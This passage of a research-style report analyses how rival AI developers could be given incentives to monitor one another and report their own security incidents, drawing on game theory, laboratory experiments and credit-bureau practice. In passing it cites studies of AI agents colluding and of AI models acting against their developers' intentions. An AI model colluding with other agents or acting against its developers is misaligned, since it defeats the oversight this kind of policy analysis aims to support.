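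Naghizadeh and Liu assume that monitoring is free and that its accuracy is fixed. In practice, companies would have to pay for it, and each would prefer to free-ride on the others. In the five-company illustration, a 20% chance of detecting a concealed breach could come from four companies that each have about a 5.4% chance of noticing it. If one of them stops monitoring, the probability falls to about 15%, and the fifth company needs a discount factor of 0.92 instead of 0.89 to keep disclosing. The company that stopped saves the whole cost of its monitoring, and its own chance of being caught doesn't change, because that depends on the other four.

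## Whether reporting one's own incidents can be tied to watching others

A developer's monitoring exposes only its rivals' incidents, so monitoring more doesn't by itself give it more reason to report its own. Any link between monitoring and reporting has to come from the rules of the exchange, starting with who receives an alert.

### Who receives the alert

Suppose six developers trade monitoring by proportional response, and one of them finds signs of a break-in at another. If the alert goes only to the affected developer, as in the password scheme, every member can welcome the monitoring, because it will learn of its own break-ins early and nobody else will hear about them. But the affected developer can then say nothing about the break-in and still get just as much monitoring from its rivals.

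If the alert goes to all six developers, they all learn of the incident, but monitoring becomes a risk to the developer it covers. Suppose an early warning benefits the affected developer by 4 and disclosure harms it by 5. (All the numbers in these examples are invented.) A private alert then leaves it 4 better off, while an alert to everyone leaves it 1 worse off. If it already knew about the break-in, the warning has no benefit, and an alert to everyone leaves it 5 worse off.

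Under proportional response, a developer can lower its risk of being found out by watching others less, because they will then watch it less. The members with the most to hide would therefore monitor the least, and rivals would be least likely to find them out.

Three changes to the rules might prevent this. The group could limit alerts to members that both monitor others and report their own incidents. Members could earn credit for reporting an incident before a rival finds it. Or alerts could go to the affected developer first and to the whole group after a deadline.

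### Access for members that both watch and report

Suppose disclosure costs a developer 5, whether it reports the incident itself or a rival reveals it. If a rival does, the developer also loses its access to the group's alerts, which is worth 8 to it after subtracting what it spends on monitoring. With a detection probability of q, concealment costs 13q on average. Reporting is at least as good when:

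**5 ≤ 13q, or q ≥ 5/13, which is about 0.38**

This is a simpler version of the repeated sharing game, in which the 8 includes the whole value of future cooperation. The probability covers the whole period in which the incident could come to light, so it needn't be high in any one month. A 4% chance each month adds up to 39% over a year. In a group of six, it would also be enough if each of the five rivals had a little over a 9% chance of finding the incident.

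The rule can make a developer's incentive to report depend on how much it monitors others. Under proportional response, a developer that watches more receives more alerts, so it has more to lose. Its rivals also watch it more closely. The table is based on the assumption that extra monitoring brings fewer and fewer additional alerts but steadily raises the probability of detection.

| Developer's monitoring, compared with the usual amount | Value of its access | Detection probability | Average cost of concealing an incident |
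|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6 | 20% | 2.2 |
| The usual amount | 8 | 40% | 5.2 |
| One and a half times | 9 | 60% | 8.4 |

The loss from reporting is 5 in every row. A developer therefore reports its incidents if it does at least the usual amount of monitoring, and conceals them if it does half that amount.

But the developer chooses its own row. By cutting its monitoring to half, it gives up 2 in access and saves 2.8 if it has an incident to conceal. The cut is worthwhile only for a developer that puts the chance of an incident above 71%, and most worthwhile for one that already has an incident to conceal.

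A minimum contribution would remove that choice. If members had to do at least the usual amount of monitoring to receive any alerts, a developer with a secret could only stay or leave. It would lose 8 for certain by leaving and 5 by reporting, so it should stay and report. This works only if the developer would lose more by giving up access than by disclosing. If access were worth 3, the developer would leave, unless leaving would look suspicious.

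*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes part of this rule. It recommends a dedicated organisation for sharing security information about AI, and suggests members might pay fees, meet expectations about what they contribute and, "where appropriate", accept incident-reporting requirements tied to the benefits of taking part. It presents these as standard ways to prevent free-riding in other sectors. More than 20 leaders and experts helped rank the paper's priorities, placing information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, but the paper doesn't list sharing among the recommendations close to Irregular's business.

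The proposal is only a sentence or two long and doesn't explain how the organisation would discover that a member had failed to report something. Liu, Zafar and Au (2013), in *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, identified the same gap in the US financial industry's information-sharing body. In their model, members free-ride or share nothing when the fee depends on a member's size or on how much information it requests. A fee based on what each member contributes would work better, but it is hard to measure how much a member is withholding. Requiring members to monitor one another would give the group at least a partial measure. In the access rule, the monitoring duty therefore makes the reporting duty enforceable, but *AI Security Priorities* leaves out monitoring.

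### Credit for reporting first

Suppose the group gives a developer a credit worth 1.5 if it reports an incident before a rival finds it. The net loss from reporting is then 3.5, and the threshold falls to 3.5/13, or about 0.27. Each of the five rivals now needs a little over a 6% chance of finding the incident, about a third less than without the credit.

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that someone who has done harm will confess if the penalty for confessing is no more than the penalty for concealment multiplied by the chance that the authorities discover it. If the authorities set the penalty for confessing equal to that amount, people have as much reason as before to avoid doing harm, but the authorities no longer have to investigate those who confess. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they can accept a certain, smaller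 penalty instead of the chance of a larger one.

So the discount for confessing should be larger when detection is less likely. In the example, if the detection probability is 20%, the average loss from concealment is 2.6, so the credit has to be at least 2.4. At 10%, it has to be at least 3.7. Kaplow and Shavell also argue for a large discount when someone confesses before investigators have much evidence, and a small one when they already have a lot. They thought that discounts in practice were often too small, and that the same reasoning applies to private arrangements, such as an employer treating staff who admit to theft more leniently than staff it catches.

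A group of developers has less control over penalties than a government does. It can't stop customers from leaving or suing a developer that reports an incident, so it has to offer that developer something to offset the losses. It could excuse the developer from some of its monitoring, but the group would then be less likely to find the next incident. Extra alerts or a lower membership fee would avoid that problem.

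The credit can also be too large. With a detection probability of 50%, the developer would report even without a credit, because it would lose 6.5 by concealing the incident. A credit of 1.5 would then only reduce its loss from incidents, which gives it less reason to prevent them.

The group might do better to reduce what a developer loses by reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve AI agents, suggests that standard reports should avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each covers many incidents. It cites European aviation rules as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with protection for those who report. If the developer lost only 2 by reporting anonymously, but still lost 13 if detected, the threshold would fall to 0.15, a much bigger improvement than the credit brings. But this may not be achievable in a group of six,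 whose members could often guess which of them had written a report.

Competition authorities use a harsher version of the same idea against cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) explains that the first company to confess receives immunity while the others face severe penalties, which creates a "race to confess". The paper applies the method to AI agents that collude and stresses that earlier disclosures must earn larger benefits than late or partial ones.

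A cartel member has to worry that its partners will confess first. A developer that has suffered a break-in usually shares the secret with no one, so only the rivals monitoring it might report the break-in first, and if they monitor it badly, it has no reason to hurry. But when one intruder breaks into several developers, a report by any of them may lead investigators to the others. If a second victim thinks there is an even chance that the first will come forward with evidence against both, its expected loss from concealment is 6.5 and it should report too. Credit for the earliest report would have the most effect in these cases. The group would have to accept a short first notice and wait for the details, or members would rush out inaccurate reports.

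### Alerts with a deadline

Under the third rule, a developer that receives an alert has a fixed time to report the incident to the group. If it doesn't report in time, the alert goes to everyone. The delay gives the developer time to fix the vulnerability before others hear of it, or to show that the alert was mistaken.

California's law offers a comparison for the length of the delay. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines these incidents narrowly. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of incidents in which AI models acted against their developers' intentions, found that nearly all of its cases appear to fall outside the law. An exchange would therefore need its own definition of an incident as well as its own deadline.

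A deadline would also help with a problem that *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) identifies in laws that require companies to report breaches. An auditor that finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company concealed it or didn't know about it. A severe penalty would therefore also punish companies that didn't know, but companies may prefer to pay a mild one because disclosure has its own costs. A stock market study they cite found that breached companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement. Their model predicts that it may be difficult to set penalties so that the law does more good than harm, even on optimistic assumptions about how useful the reports are.

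Companies may even prefer not to know about incidents, because a developer that has received a dated alert can no longer claim ignorance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, describes how policyholders and insurers who fear liability sometimes call lawyers before engineers and suppress forensic findings that could become evidence of negligence.

The deadline also gives a developer that does know about its break-in a reason to wait. If it may report after the alert arrives and keep its access, it loses only 5q by waiting, which is never more than the 5 it would lose by reporting at once. It therefore does at least as well by staying quiet and reporting only if someone finds the evidence. The table shows how the threshold depends on what a developer loses when it reports only after an alert.

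| What a developer loses by reporting only after an alert | Detection probability at which it reports at once | The same, with a credit of 1.5 for reporting first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the cost of disclosure | 100% | 70% |
| Half the value of its access (4) | 56% | 39% |
| All the value of its access (8) | 38% | 27% |

The first row is the fairest to developers that didn't know about their break-ins, but without a credit it does almost nothing to encourage early reports. The last row encourages early reports the most, but it treats a developer that missed a break-in the same as one that hid it. The middle row with a credit needs about the same detection probability as the basic access rule and is more lenient toward a developer that missed the break-in. It is probably the best compromise, though a developer that can prove when it discovered the incident should be able to recover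 the lost access.

Penalties for unreported incidents also change how companies spend their security budgets. In Laube and Böhme's model (*Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, 2015), companies that must report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them, although stricter enforcement may change the balance. A group of AI developers would welcome some extra spending on detection, since a developer can report only what it has found, but it would not welcome less prevention.

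### Better data for honest members

Instead of giving each member full access or none, the group could match the quality of the information a member receives to what that member contributes. Computer scientists have studied this approach for shared data.

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) considers parties that all want to estimate the same average and must pay for each observation. Suppose nine companies want to know the average size of a type of attack, and each would pay for 90 observations if it worked alone. By the paper's formulas, the group does best if each company collects 30 observations and shares them, which cuts each company's combined cost of observations and errors to a third of what it would be alone. But a company that collects nothing and uses the others' 240 observations cuts its own cost to 19% of what it would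 be alone.

A company can get round a rule that gives the pooled data only to companies that submit at least 30 observations. It can invent 30, collect everyone else's real observations and discard its own fake ones. It can make the fakes more convincing by gathering a few real observations and generating the rest to match.

Chen and colleagues compare each company's submission with a sample of the others' data. The company receives that sample intact and the rest with random noise added. The further its average is from the sample's, the greater the noise. A company that collects little or makes up data will tend to be further off, so it gets worse data back. They proved that if the others are honest, no company can gain by collecting less or lying, and that the total cost is at most twice the lowest possible. With four or fewer companies, the method pools the data without adding noise, but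 the companies together collect only as much as one of them would alone.

In this model, nobody profits from a rival's mistakes. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) adds that motive. Without any safeguard, a company can always gain by distorting its contribution a little more, so no honest equilibrium exists. The paper restores honesty by making each company pay the others in proportion to the squared distance between its contribution and the group's average, so honest companies break even on average. With six members, joining is better than working alone if a company gives its own accuracy at least about a quarter as much weight as its rivals' errors, a condition even fierce competitors should easily meet.

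Where payments are impossible, Dorner and colleagues propose sending a noisier estimate to any company whose contribution looks suspicious. They later corrected their theorem about this version because it was missing an assumption. A company that ignores the group's estimate loses nothing when the estimate gets noisier, so it can distort its contributions without limit. Likewise, the access rule can deter only members that value the alerts.

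Methods like these could work for misuse signals. If several developers see the same abusers, their data should roughly agree, and a developer that did little monitoring would stand out. The methods don't suit self-reports of break-ins, which happen to one developer at a time. If one member reports a break-in and five report none, the comparison makes the honest member look like the outlier. Blurring an urgent warning would also deprive other members of information they need, as withholding it would.

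### Worthless reports and false accusations

A credit for self-reports may encourage developers to file reports that nobody needs. If a developer loses 0.2 by disclosing a trivial incident and receives a credit of 1.5, it gains 1.3 each time it files one. It could then use those credits to make up for poor monitoring. No developer would invent a serious break-in for the same credit, because it would still lose 3.5 overall.

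Clinton, Zeng and Chen (2025) warn in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* that any scheme that rewards quantity invites fabricated or low-quality data. Their remedy, like earlier ones, compares each member's data with everyone else's, so it has the same difficulty with rare events, though it needs weaker assumptions. A simpler remedy for incident reports is to scale the credit to the member's loss from disclosure. At 30%, a serious break-in still earns 1.5, but the trivial incident earns only 0.06 and is no longer worth filing. The group would need a way to judge how serious an incident was, preferably from facts that members can check, such as whether the intruder reached a model's weights.

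False accusations are more dangerous, because competitors have a motive to make them. In the model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a company's profit rises when its rivals' costs rise, and rises more when their products are similar. A developer might therefore gain from a false accusation that led to a costly investigation of a rival.

The deadline rule gives the accused developer time to answer before anyone else learns of the accusation. The group could also require evidence that the developer can check against its own records, and could suspend members whose alerts repeatedly prove unfounded.

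The group would still make honest mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if everyone who has something to report does so, the only people left to punish for concealment are innocent. If the group had a 2% chance of wrongly deciding that a secure developer had concealed a break-in, that developer would lose 0.26 on average, which it may accept. The group could demand stronger evidence, but if that cut the detection probability from 40% to 20%, the average loss from concealment would be only 2.6 and developers would stop reporting. Suspending access for a limited time would harm an innocent developer less than expulsion would, but it would also deter concealment less.

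### Members of unequal size

The access rule puts the least pressure on developers that place the least value on the others' alerts. With a disclosure cost of 5, a large developer that valued the alerts at 2 would report only if the detection probability were at least 71%. A small developer that valued them at 20 would report if the probability were at least 20%. The large developer's threshold would be higher still if disclosure cost it more because it had more customers to lose.

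Fines could make up the difference in theory. Liu and colleagues considered charging a company for the losses its failure causes everyone else, but concluded that fines of that size would discourage companies from joining. They proposed insurance instead. Each member pays into a fund a premium equal to the group's average expected loss, and the fund compensates members that suffer a breach. Large companies pay extra to subsidize small ones that would otherwise pay too much for the risk they bring.

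A company has to reveal a breach to claim insurance for it, an advantage that Liu and colleagues don't dwell on. In the example, a payment of 5 would cover the whole cost of disclosure, however poor the group's monitoring was. But insurance weakens the incentive to prevent breaches. Every member pays the average, so a company in a group of six that reduces its own expected loss by 6 lowers its premium by only 1. The group would have to set minimum security standards or make members bear part of their own losses.

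Small companies can have the opposite problem of having nothing to offer. In interviews for *A Structured Analysis of Information Security Incidents in the Maritime Sector* (2021), companies that stayed out of sharing groups said they had no incidents of their own to contribute or distrusted the other members. Only a handful of companies took part, so the interviews can't show how common these reasons are, but they do suggest that a group shouldn't demand regular incident reports. A duty to monitor suits such companies better, because a developer can keep watch for others even in a year when it has no incidents of its own.

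### Incidents that no rival could see

If an employee copies a model's weights onto a drive and walks out, rivals may never see any sign of it. The detection probability is then close to zero, and the developer will report the theft only if the credit makes up for everything it loses by disclosing. More monitoring by rivals wouldn't help, so reporting these incidents can't be tied to watching others.

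However, the developer's own staff may know about an incident. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) considers how governments could set up an office that investigates tips about AI companies and offers tipsters payment or protection. Such an office could also strengthen an exchange when rivals see only part of what happens. If rivals have a 20% chance of finding an incident and an employee has an independent 25% chance of revealing it, the combined chance is 40%, which is just enough to make reporting worthwhile without a credit.

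Nobody knows how many incidents rivals can't see. *Deviant Machines* calls the incidents missing from the record the "dark figure", a term from criminology. It notes that a dataset from Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, moved the earliest known activity by AI agents of the kind it studies from May back to March, two months before any incident that developers had disclosed, and possibly to November 2025. Outsiders can evidently find some of what developers haven't published. Two interviewees in the maritime study also knew of unpublished incidents at other companies, without any formal arrangement to look for them.

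Planted evidence would show whether members are monitoring. If an outside body counted how many of the planted signs members found, the results could also help the group estimate its probability of detecting real incidents. But the estimate would apply only to incidents that leave similar signs, and a developer deciding whether to conceal a theft would know better than the testers what traces the theft had left.

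## Laboratory experiments on exchanging favours

In theory, two parties trading favours could run a chip scheme, or each could refuse to help because it expects the other to refuse. Either outcome can be an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which one people will reach, but experiments can show it.

### A favour that may be cheap or expensive

Degan and colleagues recruited 194 people, mostly undergraduates, at a Canadian laboratory between 2019 and 2022. In each round, two anonymous players decided at the same time whether to do each other a favour. A favour gave the recipient 10 points. It had a 45% chance of costing the giver 1 point, and otherwise cost 11 points in half of the sessions and 15 in the rest. Only the giver knew the cost. The two players never had a low cost in the same round, so at most one favour per round gave the recipient more than it cost the giver.

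After each round there was an 85% chance of another with the same partner, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.85. A match lasted about seven rounds on average, and each person played about a dozen matches. In half of the sessions, the screen also showed in large type how many more favours the player had received than given, which players could already work out from the history on the screen.

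Under these terms, a discount factor of 0.20 would be enough for players to do every low-cost favour if they could see each other's costs. In the earlier example of two AI developers trading alerts, the threshold was 0.87, because opportunities were rarer and an alert was more burdensome relative to its benefit. But when costs are hidden, a player can refuse a low-cost favour without being detected, just as when opportunities are hidden. However patient the players are, it is therefore not rational for both to do every low-cost favour.

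On average, players did 54% of the cheap favours and 11% of the expensive ones. Roughly one in five of the favours they did therefore cost the giver more than the recipient gained. The last column of the table uses these rates to estimate how much of the possible joint gain the players achieved.

| High cost | Balance displayed | Cheap favours done | Expensive favours done | Share of possible gain |
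|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 51% | 11% | 44% |
| 11 | No | 48% | 9% | 47% |
| 15 | Yes | 54% | 14% | 44% |
| 11 | Yes | 62% | 10% | 61% |

Degan and colleagues report a higher figure, an average efficiency of 63%, because their scale starts from the worst possible play, in which people do only the expensive favours. On that scale, two players who never helped each other would score about 12% when the high cost was 11, and about 40% when it was 15. The share of the possible gain is a better measure of how much people cooperated.

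If each player had started with two chips and followed the chip rules, they would have achieved about 86% of the possible gain, and neither would have had a reason to cheat. The players gained far more than they would have in the equilibrium where nobody helps, but much less than this simple scheme would have allowed. Hidden costs are a likely reason for the shortfall, although the experiment had no sessions with visible costs for comparison.

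### Who kept count

Degan and colleagues also estimated which strategies best explained people's choices in the last five matches of each session.

| High cost | Balance displayed | Never help | Help whenever it is cheap | Help when cheap, but stop when one or two favours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 46% | 27% | 12% |
| 11 | No | 52% | 15% | 29% |
| 15 | Yes | 44% | 24% | 25% |
| 11 | Yes | 19% | 42% | 39% |

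Never helping was the most common strategy in three of the four versions, even on such generous terms. Many of the other participants were more trusting than self-interest would justify. They helped whenever it cost little, however many favours they were owed, which a partner who never helps can exploit. Some of them may have had a limit that they didn't reach in a short match, so the last column probably understates how many were keeping count.

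Players' choices from round to round also suggest that they kept a rough tally of favours. Players who had given more favours than they had received were 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to do a favour that cost them little. Those whose partner had helped in the first round were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to help later.

The share of people who kept count was 11 or 12 percentage points higher when the balance was displayed, but the estimates are imprecise enough that this could be chance. When the high cost was 11, displaying the balance meant that far fewer people refused all help, and efficiency rose significantly. When the high cost was 15, the display made little difference to either. A shared tally of favours would cost AI developers almost nothing, so it is worth having even though this evidence is mixed.

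One strategy that hardly anyone used is especially relevant to self-reports. It requires a player who has fallen too far behind in favours to do the next one even if the cost is high. When the high cost was 11, this would have achieved about 98% of the possible gain, and it was in each player's interest to comply. Degan and colleagues suggest that people find it more acceptable to give a generous partner a rest than to make a debtor do a very costly favour.

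For an AI developer, reporting its own break-in is usually the kind of favour that requires a large sacrifice. A group that expected members to repay favours with such reports would rely on behaviour that was almost absent in the laboratory.

### Sharing with a rival

Degan and colleagues' players had no reason to want each other to do badly. Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013) added rivalry in *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy*. They were interested in why the FBI and the CIA had failed to share leads before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They had 100 people work in pairs to complete a four-entry database that identified targets. In the simplest version, each player held two entries and could send them to the other at a cost of $1 each. Players could also send false entries at the same price.

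Under one set of rules, both players earned $12 if either completed the database correctly, while under the other, only the first to do so earned $24. Players sent an average of 1.62 of their two entries when they shared the reward and 1.28 when the winner took everything, a drop of only about a fifth. Self-interested players would send nothing in a single round of the winner-takes-all game, but these players stayed with the same partner for 16 rounds, which gave them a reason to build trust.

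Rivalry also made lying much more common, though it remained fairly rare. The increase is surprising because a false entry cost $1 and silence was free. Under the shared reward, a lie cancelled the goodwill that a partner had earned by sharing in the previous round. A group of AI developers should plan for false alerts even if sending one costs more than saying nothing.

Rivals may also start from very different positions. In *When Goliath Shares with David* (Ganglmair and Holcomb, 2026), 118 students took turns sharing ideas with a competitor. Players earned money for each idea they had and for having more ideas than the other player. The first player began with a stock of ideas and chose whether to share it. On each later turn, the player had a 90% chance of getting a new idea. The match ended as soon as a player didn't get a new idea or chose not to share one.

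Students with three ideas shared them 95% of the time if the rival had two, but only 64% of the time if the rival had none, a case in which the model predicted that nobody would share. Students with two ideas shared about 80% of the time whether the rival had one or none. Once the first player had shared, the size of the initial gap in ideas made no detectable difference to how long the exchange lasted.

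If the same is true of AI developers, a large one may be reluctant to make the first move with a small one, but the exchange could be stable once it begins. Ganglmair and Holcomb suggest pilot projects and disclosure in phases, so that whoever moves first gives up less. For example, a large developer could share the network addresses of known abusers before it shares details of how it detects them.

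The students shared much more than Degan and colleagues' players did. Between 82% and 98% of second players with a new idea passed it on. One likely reason is that withholding an idea ended the match at once, so nobody could conceal one and continue to benefit. Developers that conceal break-ins might not lose their partners' help.

Lenders face a similar choice about whether to tell competitors about their borrowers, as many do through credit bureaus. Brown and Zehnder (2010), in *The emergence of information sharing in credit markets*, created an experimental market where shared information helped lenders tell good borrowers from bad ones but could also weaken their hold on their own customers. Lenders shared significantly more often when they would otherwise have known less about the borrowers. Stronger competition reduced sharing, although Brown and Zehnder considered this effect much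 less important in the working-paper version. AI developers are in a similar position when abusers move between services. But a lender that shares a borrower's record reveals little about its own failures, so the result applies to misuse signals more than to break-ins.

### Reporting one's own accidents

Murphy and Stranlund (2005), in *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, tested self-reporting directly. Each of 180 students chose how likely an accident would be, and earned more by taking less care. Students faced a 60% chance of an audit and paid a $2.50 fine if it revealed an accident, so concealing one cost $1.50 on average. In some versions, students could commit in advance to disclosing any accident in return for a smaller fine.

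By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, people who cared only about average earnings would disclose if the fine for disclosing was below $1.50, but not if it was above.

| Fine for a disclosed accident | Students who chose to disclose | Expected accidents among the 180 students |
|---|---|---|
| No option to disclose | – | 92 |
| $2.35 | 21% | 83 |
| $1.50 | 44% | 91 |
| $0.97 | 65% | 112 |

Disclosure rose steadily as the fine fell, with no jump at $1.50. About a fifth of students disclosed when concealing would have cost less on average, and about a third concealed when disclosure was clearly cheaper. Attitudes to risk may explain some of these choices. The thresholds calculated for the access rule are therefore best treated as points around which reporting becomes more likely. A group that only just met the threshold could still miss many incidents.

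The results also support the warning that credit for self-reports can be too generous. The lowest fine led to the most disclosures but raised the expected number of accidents by 22%, because students who planned to disclose took less care. With a fine of $1.50, accidents barely changed, but fewer than half of the students disclosed.

In another version, students had to pay 20 cents to find out whether they'd had an accident, and couldn't disclose one without paying. With the fine at $0.97, the share who disclosed fell from 65% to 52%. A developer that has to search for its own break-ins faces a similar cost.

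Experiments on cartels are relevant to incidents that several developers know about. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2014) gave immunity to the first member of a cartel to report it. High fines then strongly deterred people from forming cartels, even when outsiders had no chance of detecting them, mainly because people feared their partners would report them. In an earlier experiment, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (2008), players systematically reported cartels when doing so earned them a reward.

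But Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen found in *The leniency rule revisited* that a leniency rule had no effect on cartels. In their experiment, the same three firms competed repeatedly and players could communicate openly. Two developers that had suffered the same break-in could also talk to each other, and might agree to keep quiet. The fear that another victim will report first is therefore a less dependable incentive than the earlier experiments suggest.

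### How far the results apply to AI companies

Players in Degan and colleagues' study earned an average of about C$28, including C$15 for turning up. An AI company deciding whether to disclose a break-in could lose millions, and its lawyers would review the decision. The lawyers would probably stop most expensive favours of the kind that students did out of generosity or by mistake. But a company can write down a chip scheme and explain it to its partners, whereas the students had to arrive at one without speaking. Companies could therefore do better or worse than the students, so the percentages are a poor forecast of how often companies would cooperate.

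The experiments are more useful for comparing rules. Students kept rough track of favours, hesitated to make the first move when they had much more to give, and disclosed more when they had less to lose by it. Companies have similar reasons to do the same. *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information*, a survey of participants in a Swiss centre for sharing such information, gives some support from practitioners. How much its 262 respondents shared depended partly on whether they expected valuable information in return.

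A student who cheated an anonymous partner would soon be matched with someone else, but an AI company would face the same few rivals for years. That could help cooperation, because a company that cheats has more to lose, or hurt it, because grudges can last. Degan and colleagues note that communication could improve cooperation but might also lead people to lie to get more favours.

Unequal power is harder to reproduce in the laboratory. Ganglmair and Holcomb gave some students more ideas than others, but no student could hire away a rival's staff, undercut its prices or lobby for a law that would hurt it. A small developer might keep helping a large one because it feared such retaliation, which would make the exchange look healthier than it was.

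The number of companies also matters. In Ganglmair and Holcomb's experiment, well over half of the unexplained variation in who made the first move came from lasting differences between individuals. When the gap was largest, reluctant students handed over their ideas 37% of the time, while more willing students did so about 90% of the time. Such differences average out across a hundred students, but among six companies, one or two reluctant chief executives could decide whether an exchange starts at all.

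None of these experiments tested whether people who monitor others more become more willing to report their own incidents. Murphy and Stranlund came closest, but their audits happened automatically. Students did not have to pay to watch each other and could not reduce the chance of an audit by watching others less.

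## Industries where rivals pool data or inspect one another

Rivals in several industries have shared sensitive information for years, and they have far more at stake than the students did. Lenders tell one another which borrowers pay late, security companies pool evidence of attacks, and nuclear operators inspect each other's plants. These arrangements differ in what a company has to contribute, who checks its contribution and what it loses if it doesn't contribute fully. Comparing them gives some idea of which rules matter, although the rules weren't assigned at random.

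### A credit bureau that members have to feed

Before 2001, US companies that financed trucks or photocopiers for small businesses often couldn't find out whether a new customer had paid for its previous equipment. PayNet, a credit bureau founded that year, lets a lender look up other lenders' data only if it shares all its own credit files, past, present and future. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2021), in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, studied 218 lenders that joined between 2001 and 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the market.

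A lender that joins PayNet reveals which of its customers pay reliably, and competitors could use that to win them over. PayNet limits this risk by not naming the lender behind each loan in its reports and not collecting interest rates. A competitor can therefore see that a customer pays on time, but not what interest rate it would have to beat. Members also pay for each file they look up and can't download files in bulk, which prevents a lender from joining, copying everything and leaving.

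A lender that joins PayNet can withhold little information. PayNet takes the data directly from the lender's internal systems, audits it regularly and compares it with what other members report. It can also check public records, because a lender that wants the right to seize a truck if the borrower defaults has to file a public notice of its claim. If a loan appears in those notices but not in the lender's data, PayNet can tell that something is missing. PayNet expels members that misreport, and borrowers or other members may sue them.

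Lenders therefore held back mainly by joining late. They joined sooner if customers in their existing markets often switched lenders, because they had less of an advantage to protect. They also joined sooner if customers in the markets they might enter rarely switched, which suggests that outsiders there knew too little to compete. A one-standard-deviation difference between lenders on either measure shifted the joining date by about a year and a half. The lenders in Brown and Zehnder's laboratory experiment had responded to the same two pressures.

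Large lenders tended to join early and small, specialised ones late. This is encouraging for AI developers, because in the data-sharing treaty model the company with the most data might stay out. But lenders with a large share of their own markets also joined late. A developer that dominates one line of business might likewise join later than an equally large one that faces strong competition in all its markets.

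Only 23 of the 218 lenders joined the bureau in its first two years, and they had to share their files without knowing what they would get in return. Wells Fargo, an early supporter, said that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". Lenders that joined later faced less uncertainty about what they would get and more pressure to join. Borrowers were more likely to leave a lender outside the bureau if another lender had already shared their file. Their chance of leaving rose by 0.7 percentage points per quarter, from an average of about 3%, so an outsider would lose about 140 of every 1,000 such borrowers in a year instead of 115.

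Each time the number of members in an outsider's markets doubled, the outsider lost about an eighth of its market share. It was also left with worse customers, as its share of late-paying contracts rose by half a percentage point. Liberti and colleagues found that these losses eventually pushed outsiders to join.

Misuse signals could create similar pressure. If members of an AI exchange warned each other about abusers they had banned, those abusers would have more reason to try developers outside it. An outsider would then face more abuse each time a competitor joined. But PayNet took more than a decade to gather its 218 lenders, and an AI exchange might not have that long.

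PayNet also involves some self-reporting, since a loan that goes bad is partly the lender's own mistake and members have to reveal all of theirs. They can tolerate this because the reports leave out their names and the loans would be hard to hide. AI developers would find it harder to stay anonymous because there are few of them. A break-in may also be easier to hide than a loan, because there may be no public notice or second company's records to compare with the developer's account.

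### When lenders can take without giving

The large US consumer credit bureaus have no reciprocity rule, so a credit card company can buy data about other lenders' customers without supplying any about its own. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad, 2025) points out that lenders may still benefit from contributing, because people are more likely to repay a debt when a missed payment will show up on their record. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if abusers knew that it would tell other developers about any ban.

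In 2013, the credit bureaus started selling a product called Trended Data, which combined people's card balances with how much they paid each month. A card company could use it to distinguish heavy spenders from people who carried debt from month to month, and to send offers to the ones it wanted. In response, many card companies stopped supplying the payment figures.

| Type of credit | Accounts with payment figures, 2013 | Accounts with payment figures, 2022 |
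|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Car loans | 79.4% | 98.4% |
| Mortgages | 84.1% | 99.6% |
| Unsecured personal loans | 74.4% | 97.9% |

Most people pay the scheduled amount on the other loans, so the figures do little to help competitors find profitable customers. Card companies had more to lose from sharing. Companies that stopped sharing had customers who spent 31% more on average than customers of those that continued. By 2022, none of the six largest card companies supplied the figures, although they could still buy what others supplied. The US consumer finance regulator, as quoted by the trade association CDIA, found that a few companies didn't want to be at a "competitive disadvantage" by supplying data that others were withholding.

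Reciprocity might have prevented this, but evidence from Britain and Canada leaves some doubt. British lenders kept sharing card payment data after the same kind of product arrived there. They have a reciprocity rule, but they also can't use the data for marketing, and a cap on card fees makes heavy spenders less profitable. Canadian lenders kept sharing too, although they have no reciprocity rule. Companies there can't use the data to market cards to individuals, so the limit on marketing may have mattered more than reciprocity.

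AI developers could face the same problem if misuse signals turned out to have a commercial use. Account patterns shared to identify criminals might also reveal which industries relied on a competitor's model, or how much they used it. An exchange that had worked well for years could break down even though its members cared as much about security as before. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start that only security staff may see the signals and that nobody may use them for sales.

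A government can require lenders to share data, but the data may get worse as a result. Argentina's central bank announced in April 1998 that from July it would show all lenders the credit ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers. Until then, banks had reported these ratings to the central bank believing that competitors would never see them. Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess (2016), in *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation*, studied what the banks did in the three months between the announcement and the release.

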